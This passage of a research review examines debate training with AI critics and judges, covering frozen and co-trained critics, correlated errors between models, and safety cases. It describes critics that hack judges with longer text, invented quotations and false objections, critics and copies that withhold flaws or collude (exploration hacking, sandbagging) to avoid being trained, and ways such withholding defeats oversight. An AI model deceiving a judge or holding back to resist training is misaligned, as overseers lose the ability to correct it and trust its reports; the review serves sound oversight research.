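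Tricks that work on every question widen this gap, because a policy in training can carry them from one question to the next and best-of-n can't. Kenton and colleagues found that rewards on training problems and held-out problems were much closer together with the judge than with the answer key, and the difference grew when they used only a fifth of the training data. What earned reward from the judge also worked on new problems, while some of what the policy learned from the answer key did not. They suggest that a judge's mistakes are much the same from question to question, while mathematical skill is more specific. A frozen critic that misses a trick of this kind will miss it on every question.

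Harder questions could make optimising the critic more useful or less. On many of Arcadia Alignment's questions, an ordinary critic already brought the policy close to the best result the pool allowed, so an optimised critic had little to add. On harder questions it might add more, or there might be no true objection to select, as with the programming problem where no critique found a failing input.

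The judge's one-word verdicts are a less likely explanation. When Arcadia Alignment let its judge reason before answering on the programming problems, the judge alone did better, but the conclusion about optimising the critic didn't change. The critic's lead over the judge seems to matter more, as it did in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. Sonnet 4.6 is a much stronger model than its judges, so even an unoptimised critic could help them. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge solved about as many problems as the untrained policy, so a frozen copy of that policy would probably have had no lead.

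If that is the reason, training the critic was essential because it made the critic stronger than the judge, and keeping up with the policy may have been a side effect. A frozen critic that started out much stronger than the judge might then have worked. The critics that Kenton and colleagues froze may have been strong models, which would count against this explanation, but nobody can check without their names or scores.

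### An experiment that would decide

To separate these explanations, researchers could freeze a critic from the end of a successful co-training run and train a fresh policy against it. This critic would start ahead of both the policy and the judge, and it would already be able to convince that judge within the word limit. It would lack only the ability to adapt to what the new policy learns.

The experiment would compare training runs with a critic frozen at the policy's starting level, a critic trained alongside the policy, and no critic. All runs would need the same learning rate and the same number of updates to the policy's solutions, and each condition would need several random seeds. At regular intervals, the researchers would use an answer key to measure the share of flaws in the policy's current answers that the critic finds, and the judge's accuracy with and without the critic. Training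 would have to continue well past the point where the policy becomes better than the frozen critic at solving problems.

If the policy did as well with the strong frozen critic as with the co-trained one until the policy caught up with the frozen critic, it would be enough for the critic to start out more capable, and a developer could plan when to replace it. If the frozen critic's flaw recall fell sharply while it was still better at math than the policy, the developer would need a critic that adapts, however strong the frozen one was. Repeating the runs with several critiques per answer would show how much of the benefit comes from averaging. These experiments would need perhaps a dozen or more training runs on a task with known answers, and the results might still differ on tasks without known answers.

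### When the critic outgrows the judge

Updating the critic is also risky. In their first debate runs, Kenton and colleagues did not limit critique length. The critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won almost every debate because the judge tended to favour longer text. In a post about the work, they report that accuracy also collapsed. If the critic beats every answer, the reward margin is zero, so the policy has nothing to learn from.

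The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. They did not limit the critic's private reasoning. Accuracy was similar at all three limits, although at 150 words the critic began using bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will hack the judge by default unless the rules restrict it. Word limits are a crude way to do this, since they also penalize a critic that needs 300 words to explain a subtle error.

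Going second gives the critic an advantage that has little to do with the truth, because it can tailor its attack to the solution, while the policy must write a solution that withstands any attack. Kenton and colleagues accept some dishonesty from the critic because developers keep only the policy's first answer after training. They argue that a policy facing an aggressive opponent has to write exceptionally convincing solutions. But they list as a limitation that a critic that can win by being aggressive has less reason to learn how to find subtle flaws.

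Critics learned similar behaviour in a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. Qwen3-30B-A3B played both proposer and critic on competition mathematics problems, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B judged. The critic learned to harshly condemn every solution. In a four-turn version, it first agreed with the solution, then called it incorrect in its closing statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct answers. Replacing it with a judge as strong as the debaters slowed this but didn't prevent it.

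The policy's accuracy still rose, and with the weak judge it ended up between the accuracy of a policy trained without a critic and that of one trained on true answers. This can happen because a judge that rejects most correct answers may still reject flawed ones more often, so correct answers earn more reward on average. The published results come from one random seed. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the policy had nearly mastered the problems before training, so the experimenters capped its reasoning at 768 tokens (word fragments) to leave room for improvement.

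Letting the proposer reply helps to contain a bluffing critic. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. When the proposer could write a rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched that of a two-turn debate with the normal judge. The rebuttals were not fully honest either, and used capital letters and accusations, but they seemed to draw the judge's attention back to the mathematics. A rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge.

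A frozen critic can't learn any of these tricks during the run. It can't adapt to the policy either, but its rate of false objections can rise only if the policy's answers change in a way that causes more of them.

### What each arrangement costs

The table compares the ways of supplying a critic for a two-turn debate, including a critic that a developer replaces at intervals.

| Arrangement | Models in memory, besides the judge | Training spent on the critic | How the gap can open |
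|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | One | About half of each batch | The model improves faster in one role |
| Separate co-trained models | Two, both in training | A second set of updates | The critic is smaller or learns more slowly |
| Refreshed critic | Two, one in training | None, or a short burst at each refresh | The policy gets ahead between refreshes |
| Frozen critic | Two, one in training | None | The policy keeps improving |

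Sharing weights saves memory, but leaves fewer updates for the answers that the developer wants to improve. In the three-turn debate, Kenton and colleagues chose the turn to train at random, so only a third of the batch trained first solutions. Training one role may also interfere with the other, though evidence from a cooperative task suggests that this isn't inevitable. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to solve mathematics problems and to work out the right answer after reading two of its own solutions. It became better at solving problems alone than a model trained only to solve them. However, the rewards were based on true answers and neither role gained by defeating the other, so the two kinds of training were unlikely to conflict.

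Separate models can specialise, and a developer can update the critic more often than the policy, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend for their 2025 protocol. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested this with two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. The critic learned from a much stronger model's verdicts to estimate the probability of each sub-claim, and was updated five times for every proposer update. Both roles still settled into useless strategies, in which either the proposer exploited the critic's weaknesses or the debates stopped conveying information.

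Guan and Hou argue that this reflects a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can find, not just a lack of scale, but scale is hard to rule out with models this small. The questions were about passages of several thousand words, and the critic sometimes failed to state a valid probability even before training. The experiment does show that extra updates won't fix a critic that can't do the task.

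A smaller critic would reduce the compute needed for a second model, but *TraceForge* (2026) describes a failed attempt to use one. The critic had to tell genuine records of a model's reasoning from another model's imitations. Within a few hundred steps, it had learned shortcuts. It scored well on unseen test examples, but the imitator learned nothing from it. The developers switched to a critic at least as large as the imitator. This is one anecdote without figures, from a task with no judge or debate, but it is a reason to be wary of a critic's score on a fixed test set.

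A developer could avoid most of the extra compute of training two models by periodically copying the policy's weights and using the copy as the critic until the next refresh. The developer could use cross-play to choose the interval. Suppose the policy wins 60% of debates against the current critic, 62% against a critic from 5% of the run earlier, and 75% against one from 20% earlier. Refreshing every 5% of the run would then lose little, while refreshing every 20% would leave the policy with a large advantage just before each refresh. In the run by Kenton and colleagues, the critic improved mainly in the first quarter, so frequent refreshes would have mattered most then.

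Such a copy has all the policy's knowledge, but if the policy trains only on writing solutions, the copy has had no practice at criticising them. The developer could briefly train each new copy as a critic on the policy's latest answers before freezing it. That would use some of the compute saved by not training the critic, and it would again give the critic a chance to learn how to fool the judge, so the word limit would have to stay.

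## Can an equally able critic fail to expose a flaw it could find?

A critic may recognise that a solution is wrong and still fail to get the judge to reject it in a debate. It may be unable to convince the judge, it may have learned that another objection earns more reward, or it may leave the flaw out to avoid being trained to report such flaws more often. The label is then less accurate than the critic's ability would suggest, because the critic states fewer real flaws (a lower f in the earlier model) or the judge approves more answers despite hearing their flaws (a higher a).

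### Knowing the verdict without convincing the judge

In Kenton and colleagues' main training runs, the critic's reward stopped rising early. To find out whether the model had reached the limit of its ability, they trained a critic with an answer key on solutions from a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash. It learned to classify the solutions reasonably well when no judge was involved, but was slow to learn to convince the judge. Its success at classification suggests that the critic in the main runs could have done better.

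The researchers gave two possible explanations, that the judge was noisy or that it ignored critiques. Suppose the judge approves a flawed solution 90% of the time after a vague critique and 85% of the time after one that names the flaw. With eight votes per debate, the difference between two debates' scores varies by about 0.16 from chance alone, more than three times the 0.05 difference that the critic should learn from. More votes would help if the judge is noisy but not if it ignores critiques altogether, so repeating the experiment with more votes could separate the two explanations.

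The critic also had a harder task than in an ordinary debate, because it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack flawed ones. The judge was told to decide whether the final answer was right, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Even if the critic shows that a step is invalid, the solution may have reached the right number by luck, and a judge that can't solve the problem can't tell whether it did.

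A model can also reject a solution just because its own answer differs. The critic may therefore sometimes have had no flaw to point to, like the honest debaters in Barnes and Christiano's physics experiments.

### When another objection pays better

The critics trained by Kenton and colleagues stopped conceding, although most had a prompt describing an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth. Critics with the other prompt, which forbade them to suggest that a solution was correct, ended up behaving the same way. Both kinds sometimes pointed out real gaps in the reasoning and sometimes quibbled, for example over whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

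The reward explains why the honest prompt had so little effect. If the judge approves a correct solution 95% of the time when the critic concedes, conceding earns the critic 0.05, while a quibble that wins two of eight votes earns 0.25. Quibbling could therefore earn more than conceding, even though quibbles rarely won a majority.

The same incentive can lead the critic to leave out a real flaw it could have named. The critic has about 100 words, and a simple false objection may win more votes than a true one that is hard to explain. In a two-turn debate, the flawed answer still gets the right label, though the judge rejects it for a bad reason. But the objection will also work on correct answers, which shrinks the reward margin. If the policy can reply, it can refute the false objection and get its flawed answer approved.

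Kenton and colleagues also prompted the policy to hide a subtle error that changed the final answer. In some runs with the weakened judge, they prompted the critic too, telling it to lead the judge to the wrong verdict by defending wrong answers and inventing flaws in right ones. At first the policy followed its instructions, sometimes so clumsily that it wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. But training overrode the prompt, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as in ordinary runs.

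At first, the critic missed blatant errors or conceded to plainly wrong mathematics. Later it made up arithmetic errors, and training did not correct this. The judge often accepted these false claims, so its verdicts were less accurate than in debates without misleading prompts, although the policy's accuracy was similar.

A win-or-lose reward works against only half of the critic's instructions. A critic that defends a wrong answer loses the reward to the policy, but one that invents an error in a right answer wins whenever the judge believes it. The prompt to mislead may not have added much, since critics facing this weakened judge had invented quotations without it. Kenton and colleagues tested the critic with this prompt only against a policy that was also prompted to mislead, so the separate effect of the critic's prompt is unknown. They call the test relatively mild and leave models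 that have learned to mislead through training for later work.

### Holding back to avoid being trained

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model produces. A model that understood this could avoid some well-rewarded behaviour so that training never reinforces it. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines this practice as strategically altering exploration (the range of things a model tries during training) to influence the outcome.

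Suppose 500 training debates involve a certain kind of hidden flaw and the program samples eight critiques in each, for 4,000 in all. A critic that names the flaw one time in five does so about 800 times, and training soon teaches it to name the flaw routinely. A critic that names it once in a million tries has a 0.4% chance of doing so even once in those 4,000 critiques, so training almost never has a success to reinforce.

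A critic that didn't know about a flaw would produce the same record as one that withheld it. Jang and colleagues therefore add the condition that the model must have the hidden ability, which might show up when a similar question is worded differently or when someone changes the weights slightly. They also distinguish avoiding high reward altogether from avoiding only some ways of earning it. The developer would notice a critic that withheld every flaw, because it would lose so often, but if the critic left out only one kind of security hole and kept winning with ordinary objections, its reward curve would look normal.

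Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* describes critics that withhold useful critiques to make oversight less effective. Two copies of one model might do this together. Brown, Kirch and colleagues, who studied the problem in debate training in 2026, give the example of debaters that both want planted vulnerabilities to remain in a company's code. Copies are likely to have similar goals, and each could reason that the other will make the same choice, so they could coordinate without exchanging messages. This requires the models to realise that they are copies and to have goals that come from their weights, not from their different prompts.

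The reward discourages such a pact. In the earlier worked example, exposing a flaw raises the critic's average reward from 0.5 to 0.9, so training will reinforce any break from the pact.

Brown and colleagues point out that a slip undoes the behaviour only if several other conditions hold. Training must include questions on which the model holds back, the slip must change the reward, the algorithm must turn that change into an update, and the update must carry over to other questions. Ordinary faults in the training set-up can prevent any of these, so a critic can go on omitting flaws without planning to.

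### Where a safety case depends on the critic

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate and has to defend four claims:

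1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, meaning that neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued debate training during use keeps the error rate from drifting past a set limit.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

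The second claim covers only debaters that have reached equilibrium, so the error limit behind the other two claims depends on the first. To support the first claim, the developer would prove that a suitable pair of debaters exists, then cite small gains from further training and reasonable-looking outputs as evidence that training has converged. But this evidence shows only that small changes no longer help. Rewards would also level off for a critic that never tries a winning objection.

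Buhl and colleagues think exploration hacking is the main way training could converge to the wrong outcome, though they call this mostly a hunch and offer no evidence for it. They don't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking. Pfau (2025), who co-wrote the sketch, likewise treats showing convergence as essentially a matter of blocking exploration hacking in the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*. Ordinary learning failures may matter just as much. The small debaters trained by Guan and Hou settled into useless strategies, which can be explained without assuming that a model was holding back.

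A critic that withholds flaws would also undermine the fourth claim. At an error rate of 1%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions makes about ten errors, which may be too few if sabotage takes 50. But if the critic omits one kind of flaw, the true rate could be much higher than 1%, and the extra errors could all serve the same purpose.

### Training the critic against a fixed policy

Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing the policy at the end of joint training and continuing to train the critic against it. If the policy's reward doesn't fall significantly, they would take that as evidence that the policy was not exploration hacking. At an equilibrium the critic already uses its best reply, so more training should not help it. A policy that had relied on the critic to overlook its flaws would lose reward once the critic learned to attack them.

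A fall in reward shows that the critic had a better reply available, but not whether that reply was honest. In the earlier worked example, a policy with 700 correct and 300 flawed answers had an average reward of 0.756 against a critic with a flaw recall of 0.2. The table shows two possible effects of training the critic further.

| What the critic learns | Correct answers accepted | Flawed answers accepted | Policy's average reward | Reward margin |
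|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 90% | 42% | 0.756 | 0.48 |
| To expose 90% of flaws | 90% | 14% | 0.672 | 0.76 |
| To bluff about correct answers | 78% | 42% | 0.672 | 0.36 |

The policy's reward falls by the same amount in the last two rows, although the labels improve in one and get worse in the other. An answer key would be enough to tell the two cases apart. Without one, experts would have to check the new objections, which is usually easier than finding flaws unaided.

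If the reward stays level, there may be no better reply, or training may have failed to find it. A critic that was withholding a kind of objection before the policy was frozen can keep withholding it, because the test uses the same training method the critic was already resisting. The test would be more convincing if the developer repeated it with a critic from a different model, or first trained the critic on examples of good objections. Buhl and colleagues also propose estimating how much reward a debater should be able to reach by drawing many outputs from a trusted model and keeping the best.

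Average reward can also hide rare flaws. If 1% of the policy's answers contain a deliberate security hole and the judge always approves them, a critic that learns to expose every one lowers the policy's average reward by only 0.01. A developer who cares about such flaws would have to run the test on questions where they are common.

### Experiments with models built to hold back

Jang and colleagues fine-tuned reasoning models to underperform on chosen tasks, then tried to recover the hidden skill with reinforcement learning. Some models resisted this training while still performing well on related tasks. The researchers could detect these simple forms of resistance by monitoring the models' reasoning or actions, or by adding noise to the weights. Training on examples of good work quickly restored the skill.

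Brown and colleagues applied the idea to a small critic, Llama 3.1 8B, which had to agree or disagree with a frozen model's answers to multiple-choice questions. The frozen model lied on half of them. The researchers first fine-tuned the critic to defer to the frozen model on health questions. They kept only questions that the critic had answered correctly by itself, so whenever it endorsed a lie, it had already shown that it could answer correctly. They then trained it with simulated judges that penalised deferring to a health lie at different rates.

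Before this training, the critic caught 8% of the health lies, compared with 56% for the original model. Under a judge that penalised every deferral, the deferring critic reached about 74% by the end of training and was still improving, while a critic without the fine-tuning levelled off near 90%. The gap was wider under weaker judges. When a judge catches 30% of deferrals, the average reward is 0.7 for endorsing a lie and 1 for exposing it, so exposing lies is still the best strategy but the incentive is weaker. The reward is also noisier, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Two language models acting as judges gave slightly worse results than simulated judges with the same catch rate.

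This critic had no strategy and had not been trained to reason about how it was being tested. A habit of agreeing, left over from earlier training, might therefore be enough to keep a capable critic from pointing out flaws for a long time.

In another experiment, Brown and colleagues trained a single model to play both debaters, starting from a version of Qwen3-30B that they had taught to answer wrongly on every topic. A prompt told the debaters to keep answering badly on health questions, which made up about 14% of the training data. They did this clumsily, and the judge often noticed and penalised them. They also agreed with each other less on health questions than on others, which is evidence against collusion. Even so, their accuracy recovered much more slowly on health questions, especially in longer debates.

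The researchers found that the prompt had kept improvement on other topics from carrying over to health. When health questions made up half of the data, accuracy recovered at the same rate on health and other topics. Without the prompt, training on other topics alone improved health answers almost as much. A developer who didn't know which topic was affected could not rebalance the data this way. The researchers used small models and multiple-choice questions, and did not test realistic countermeasures.

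### How likely is this in current systems?

Every model that resisted training in these experiments had been trained or prompted to do so. Jang and colleagues also examined frontier models, some of which reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their training. They did so more often when they had picked up that information indirectly from their surroundings. They could devise such plans but had trouble acting on them. That finding dates from April 2026, and more capable models have appeared since.

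Redwood Research argues that deliberate withholding may be hard to sustain. If training on one withheld behaviour makes a model hold back less in general, it will try more of the behaviours it had been avoiding, and training will reinforce those too. A few mistakes by the model could then end the withholding entirely. In Redwood's earlier experiments, models performed badly unless they received a password. Demonstrations of good work usually removed the underperformance, even on somewhat different tasks. Reinforcement learning also worked, but more slowly than it would have in a rapid chain reaction. These models probably didn't understand that they were holding back.

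Redwood Research recommends training critics heavily on flaws that people have planted or already know about, including flaws in the other debater's arguments. This would also help a critic that had only learned to agree, and CriticGPT's training on planted bugs shows that the method is practical. But a critic could learn to report every flaw that a person might have planted and still withhold those it was confident no person could have found. It would have to judge correctly almost every time which flaws were safe to withhold, because training on a single planted flaw that it had wrongly withheld might lead it to report others. Whether one correction would have that effect is an open question.

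## Do debaters built from the policy's own base model share its blind spots?

Even a critic that holds nothing back can miss a flaw because it has the same gap in its knowledge as the policy. This risk is greatest when both are built from the same base model. But developers have good reasons to build them that way, and a critic built from a different base model has its own weaknesses.

### The case for one base model, and the case against

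A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, so a critic made from the policy's base model knows the facts, programming libraries and proof techniques that the policy uses. A critic from a weaker base may be unable to follow the policy's answer at all. If policy and critic also share weights, as in the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, whatever the policy learns is immediately available to the critic. A company training the world's most capable model can't get an equally capable critic from anyone else.

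Many flaws are also slips, in which the policy fails to use something it knows. In the earlier problem about the secretary's letters, the policy assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch. The correct count takes only simple combinatorics, so a copy of the policy looking for mistakes could probably have found this one. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) offers some evidence that models detect mistakes they don't mention. When researchers inserted errors into a model's written reasoning, the model often still reached the right answer, and they found a pattern in its internal activity that accompanied these hidden corrections. They describe this ability to correct errors as weak.

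The argument against a shared base is that a critic can't report what its weights don't represent. Suppose the base model learned from outdated documentation that a library function returns sorted results. The policy writes a program that relies on this, and every critic from the same base treats that line as correct. Neither more critiques nor more training will help, because the critic never flags the line.

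How much a shared base matters therefore depends on how many of the policy's flaws are slips and how many come from gaps in what the model learned. The largest studies address this indirectly, by testing whether different models get the same questions wrong.

### Correcting for accuracy

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Error consistency, a measure from research on image recognition, corrects for this. If the models' accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are independent, both will be right or both wrong on a share

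e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

of the questions. If the observed share is o, error consistency is

k = (o − e) / (1 − e)

A value of 0 means the mistakes overlap no more than chance predicts, and 1 means the models get exactly the same questions wrong. The table applies the formula to two hypothetical pairs of models, each answering 100 questions.

| Accuracy of each model | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Observed agreement (o) | Chance agreement (e) | k |
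|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85 | 10 | 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

Both pairs agree equally often, but chance explains most of the agreement between the accurate models.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) changes the measure in two ways. Its version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability that each model gives to every option instead of only its final choice. Suppose the questions in the first row have four options, and the two models choose the same wrong option on three of the five questions that both miss. They then give the same answer to 88 questions, where independent models would be expected to match on about 81.3, and the measure falls from 0.44 to 0.36.

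This distinction matters for a critic that checks an answer by solving the problem itself. If the critic reaches a different wrong answer from the policy's, it will still object, so it misses a mistake only when it reaches the same wrong answer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) use a simpler measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They take the questions that both models get wrong and count how often the wrong answers match. In the example, they match on three out of five, or 60%. Models that guessed at random among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time.

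### More accurate models make more similar mistakes

Kim and colleagues also found that wrong answers matched 60% of the time, on average, among 71 models answering four-option questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

They then estimated which traits made a pair of models match more often. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared developer raised the match rate by 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture (the design of the network) by 7.6. Pairs with neither in common still matched about 40% of the time. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often.

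Sharing an architecture is a weaker link than sharing a base model. The closest example of a shared base model is a pair of Meta's models, one of which appears to be a version of the other that can also read images. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

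Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for chance. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger in instruction-tuned models. If the trend continues, replacing a same-model critic with an equally capable model from another developer will help less and less.

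*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, but this figure is no evidence that the models share blind spots. Spiro defines an error as the model's probability forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1 and the same for every model. If two models' forecasts scattered randomly around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, unrelated to each other or to events, and half the questions resolved as yes, their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.86. All three models also overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared blind spot.

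Models acting as judges also make correlated errors, which limits how much a panel of them can add. If n judges' errors have an average correlation r, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured r = 0.39 for nine judges, which makes them worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic product labelling, found an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. By the formula, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 1.9 independent ones at the first figure and 2.9 at the second. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that changing the model family reduces shared errors without removing them.

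These studies compare answers or verdicts, and none of them measures what share of flaws a critic catches in a debate. A model that would make a certain mistake when solving a problem may still notice it in a finished solution, because checking a step is often easier than thinking of it. It may also accept a mistake it wouldn't have made itself if the solution is written persuasively enough. The correlations are a reason to test same-model critics, but a developer can't use them to work out how many flaws such a critic will miss.

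### Errors that a model corrects only in someone else's text

An experiment in *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) bears on this more directly. Tsui placed the same error either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and recorded how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is the proportional drop in the model's success rate when the error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. If a model recovers from 80% of errors in user messages and 28% of the same errors in its own replies, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%.

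The blind spot rate averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. These models had the knowledge to correct the error but didn't use it. Tsui traces this to their training data, which contain almost no examples of writers catching their own mistakes. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot rate by about 89%.

A debate critic avoids this blind spot even if its weights are identical to the policy's, because it reads the policy's answer as outside text. A policy that checks itself within its own answer still has the blind spot, which may be one reason the imagined opponent in the secretary solution found nothing wrong.

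But Tsui inserted those errors. When he took mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models but attributed them to someone else, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. A critic might do better, because it only has to point out what is wrong, while the test required a correct final answer. But if a critic's recall were only 0.1, the reward margin in the earlier worked example would be 0.44, barely above the 0.40 that the judge achieves alone.

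Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, had a small or even negative blind spot in Tsui's test, but they still seem to have trouble detecting their own natural mistakes. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B identified its own flawed reasoning as flawed 17.3% of the time, compared with 44.1% for another model's flawed reasoning. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) found the same pattern in three models, with DeepSeek-R1 scoring 36% lower on its own reasoning than on other models' reasoning.

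Part of the explanation may be that these models check their work as they write. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. Such a model has already fixed the slips that a second look could catch, so its remaining errors are more likely to come from gaps that its copies share.

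### Same-model and different-model reviewers

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, having each check its own solutions, solutions from the same model family and solutions from other families. They scored each pairing of solver and checker by how much more often the solutions the checker approved were right than the solver's solutions overall. In the earlier worked example, the judge with a critic accepted 644 answers, of which 540, or 84%, were correct. The policy was right 60% of the time, so the gain would be 24 points.

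Gains were largest when models checked another family's solutions, and almost zero when the strongest models checked their own. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the ones they were checking. Reasoning training made the Qwen models better at checking other families' solutions and worse at checking their own.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity, because strong models' mistakes are harder for any checker to reject, and when a strong model checks other families' work, that work often comes from weaker models.

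*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this by giving the same drafts to both kinds of reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote programs for 116 contest problems and then reviewed the drafts without running them. The reviewer returned either the original program or a corrected one.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Pass rate before review | Pass rate after review |
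|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% | 84.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5 fixed almost two thirds of its own failures, so most of them were not gaps in its knowledge. Some of the fixes may be luck, since a second attempt sometimes succeeds without any insight into the first. On the stronger writer's drafts, the outside reviewer fixed no more failures than the writer itself and broke four times as many working programs. Ten failures are too few to compare recall, but the difference in broken programs is clearer. In a debate, the judge could have rejected some of the false objections that led to those broken programs.

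In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) counted individual errors, which is closer to flaw recall. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts used in the test, each of which had five planted errors. A fresh copy of Opus found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. Together they found 85 (56.7%), while two reviews by Opus found 64 (42.7%). If Opus's and GPT-5.4's misses had been independent, together they would have found about 96.

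These counts give a correlation of about 0.31 between the errors that Opus and GPT-5.4 found. The advantage over two reviews by GPT-5.4 was only four points and could be due to chance, so much of the benefit may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its difference from the writer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better as an outside reviewer than Opus did. Opus scored best on code, but every outside reviewer scored better than Opus on tutorials.

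According to Song's logs, Opus also planted the errors. Each one was therefore a deliberate mistake, which favours the same-model reviewer. The experiment has other weaknesses, including Opus reviews without any raw output to check and an automatic matching program that can credit a review for naming the right line but the wrong problem.

Outside reviewers also raise false alarms, as they did on the contest programs. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports false alarms alongside recall. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote programs to solve steps of scientific problems, and scientists' tests determined which were correct. After eight readings, GPT-5.6 Terra had flagged 72.8% of the faulty programs and 36.0% of the correct ones, while Haiku, reading its own programs, had flagged about 26% and 18%. The gap between the two rates, which corresponds to the reward margin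 here, was about 37 points for Terra and 8 for Haiku. Terra is also a stronger model than Haiku, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from independence.

On general programming problems, Dong's results depended on what counted as an objection. When only faults the reviewer rated serious enough to block the program counted, Terra found 30.0% of the faulty programs, while a stronger model from Anthropic, which also developed Haiku, found only about 4%. When any complaint counted, the Anthropic model found 59.1% and Terra 34.5%. The Anthropic model had detected many of the problems but rated them as minor. Telling the critic to report every flaw could therefore matter as much as which company made the critic.

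Other studies mix models in a different kind of debate, where several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, without a critic or a judge. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) argued that mixing models would let them compensate for each other's weaknesses, but later results are mostly disappointing. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), mixed groups usually scored between the worst and the best single-model groups. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that mixed groups did worse than a group made up only of their best model in six of eight comparisons. On hard arithmetic problems, a group of Qwen and Llama models solved 33.7%, against 58.8% for Qwen models alone. Agents in such groups tend to conform, so a weaker model can talk a stronger one out of a right answer. A critic rewarded for disagreeing doesn't have that problem, though a judge might.

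### A judge related to the policy

The judge can share the policy's blind spots too. In most of the experiments described so far, the judge is a smaller model related to the debaters. Kenton and colleagues list the similar training data of their judge and policy as one difference between their experiment and people overseeing a far more capable system.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether answers from 39 other models were right. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, approved 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions). When a judge has the same wrong belief as the policy, it accepts the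 wrong answer. In the simple model of the label, this raises b, the share of flawed answers that the judge accepts when the critic has missed the flaw.

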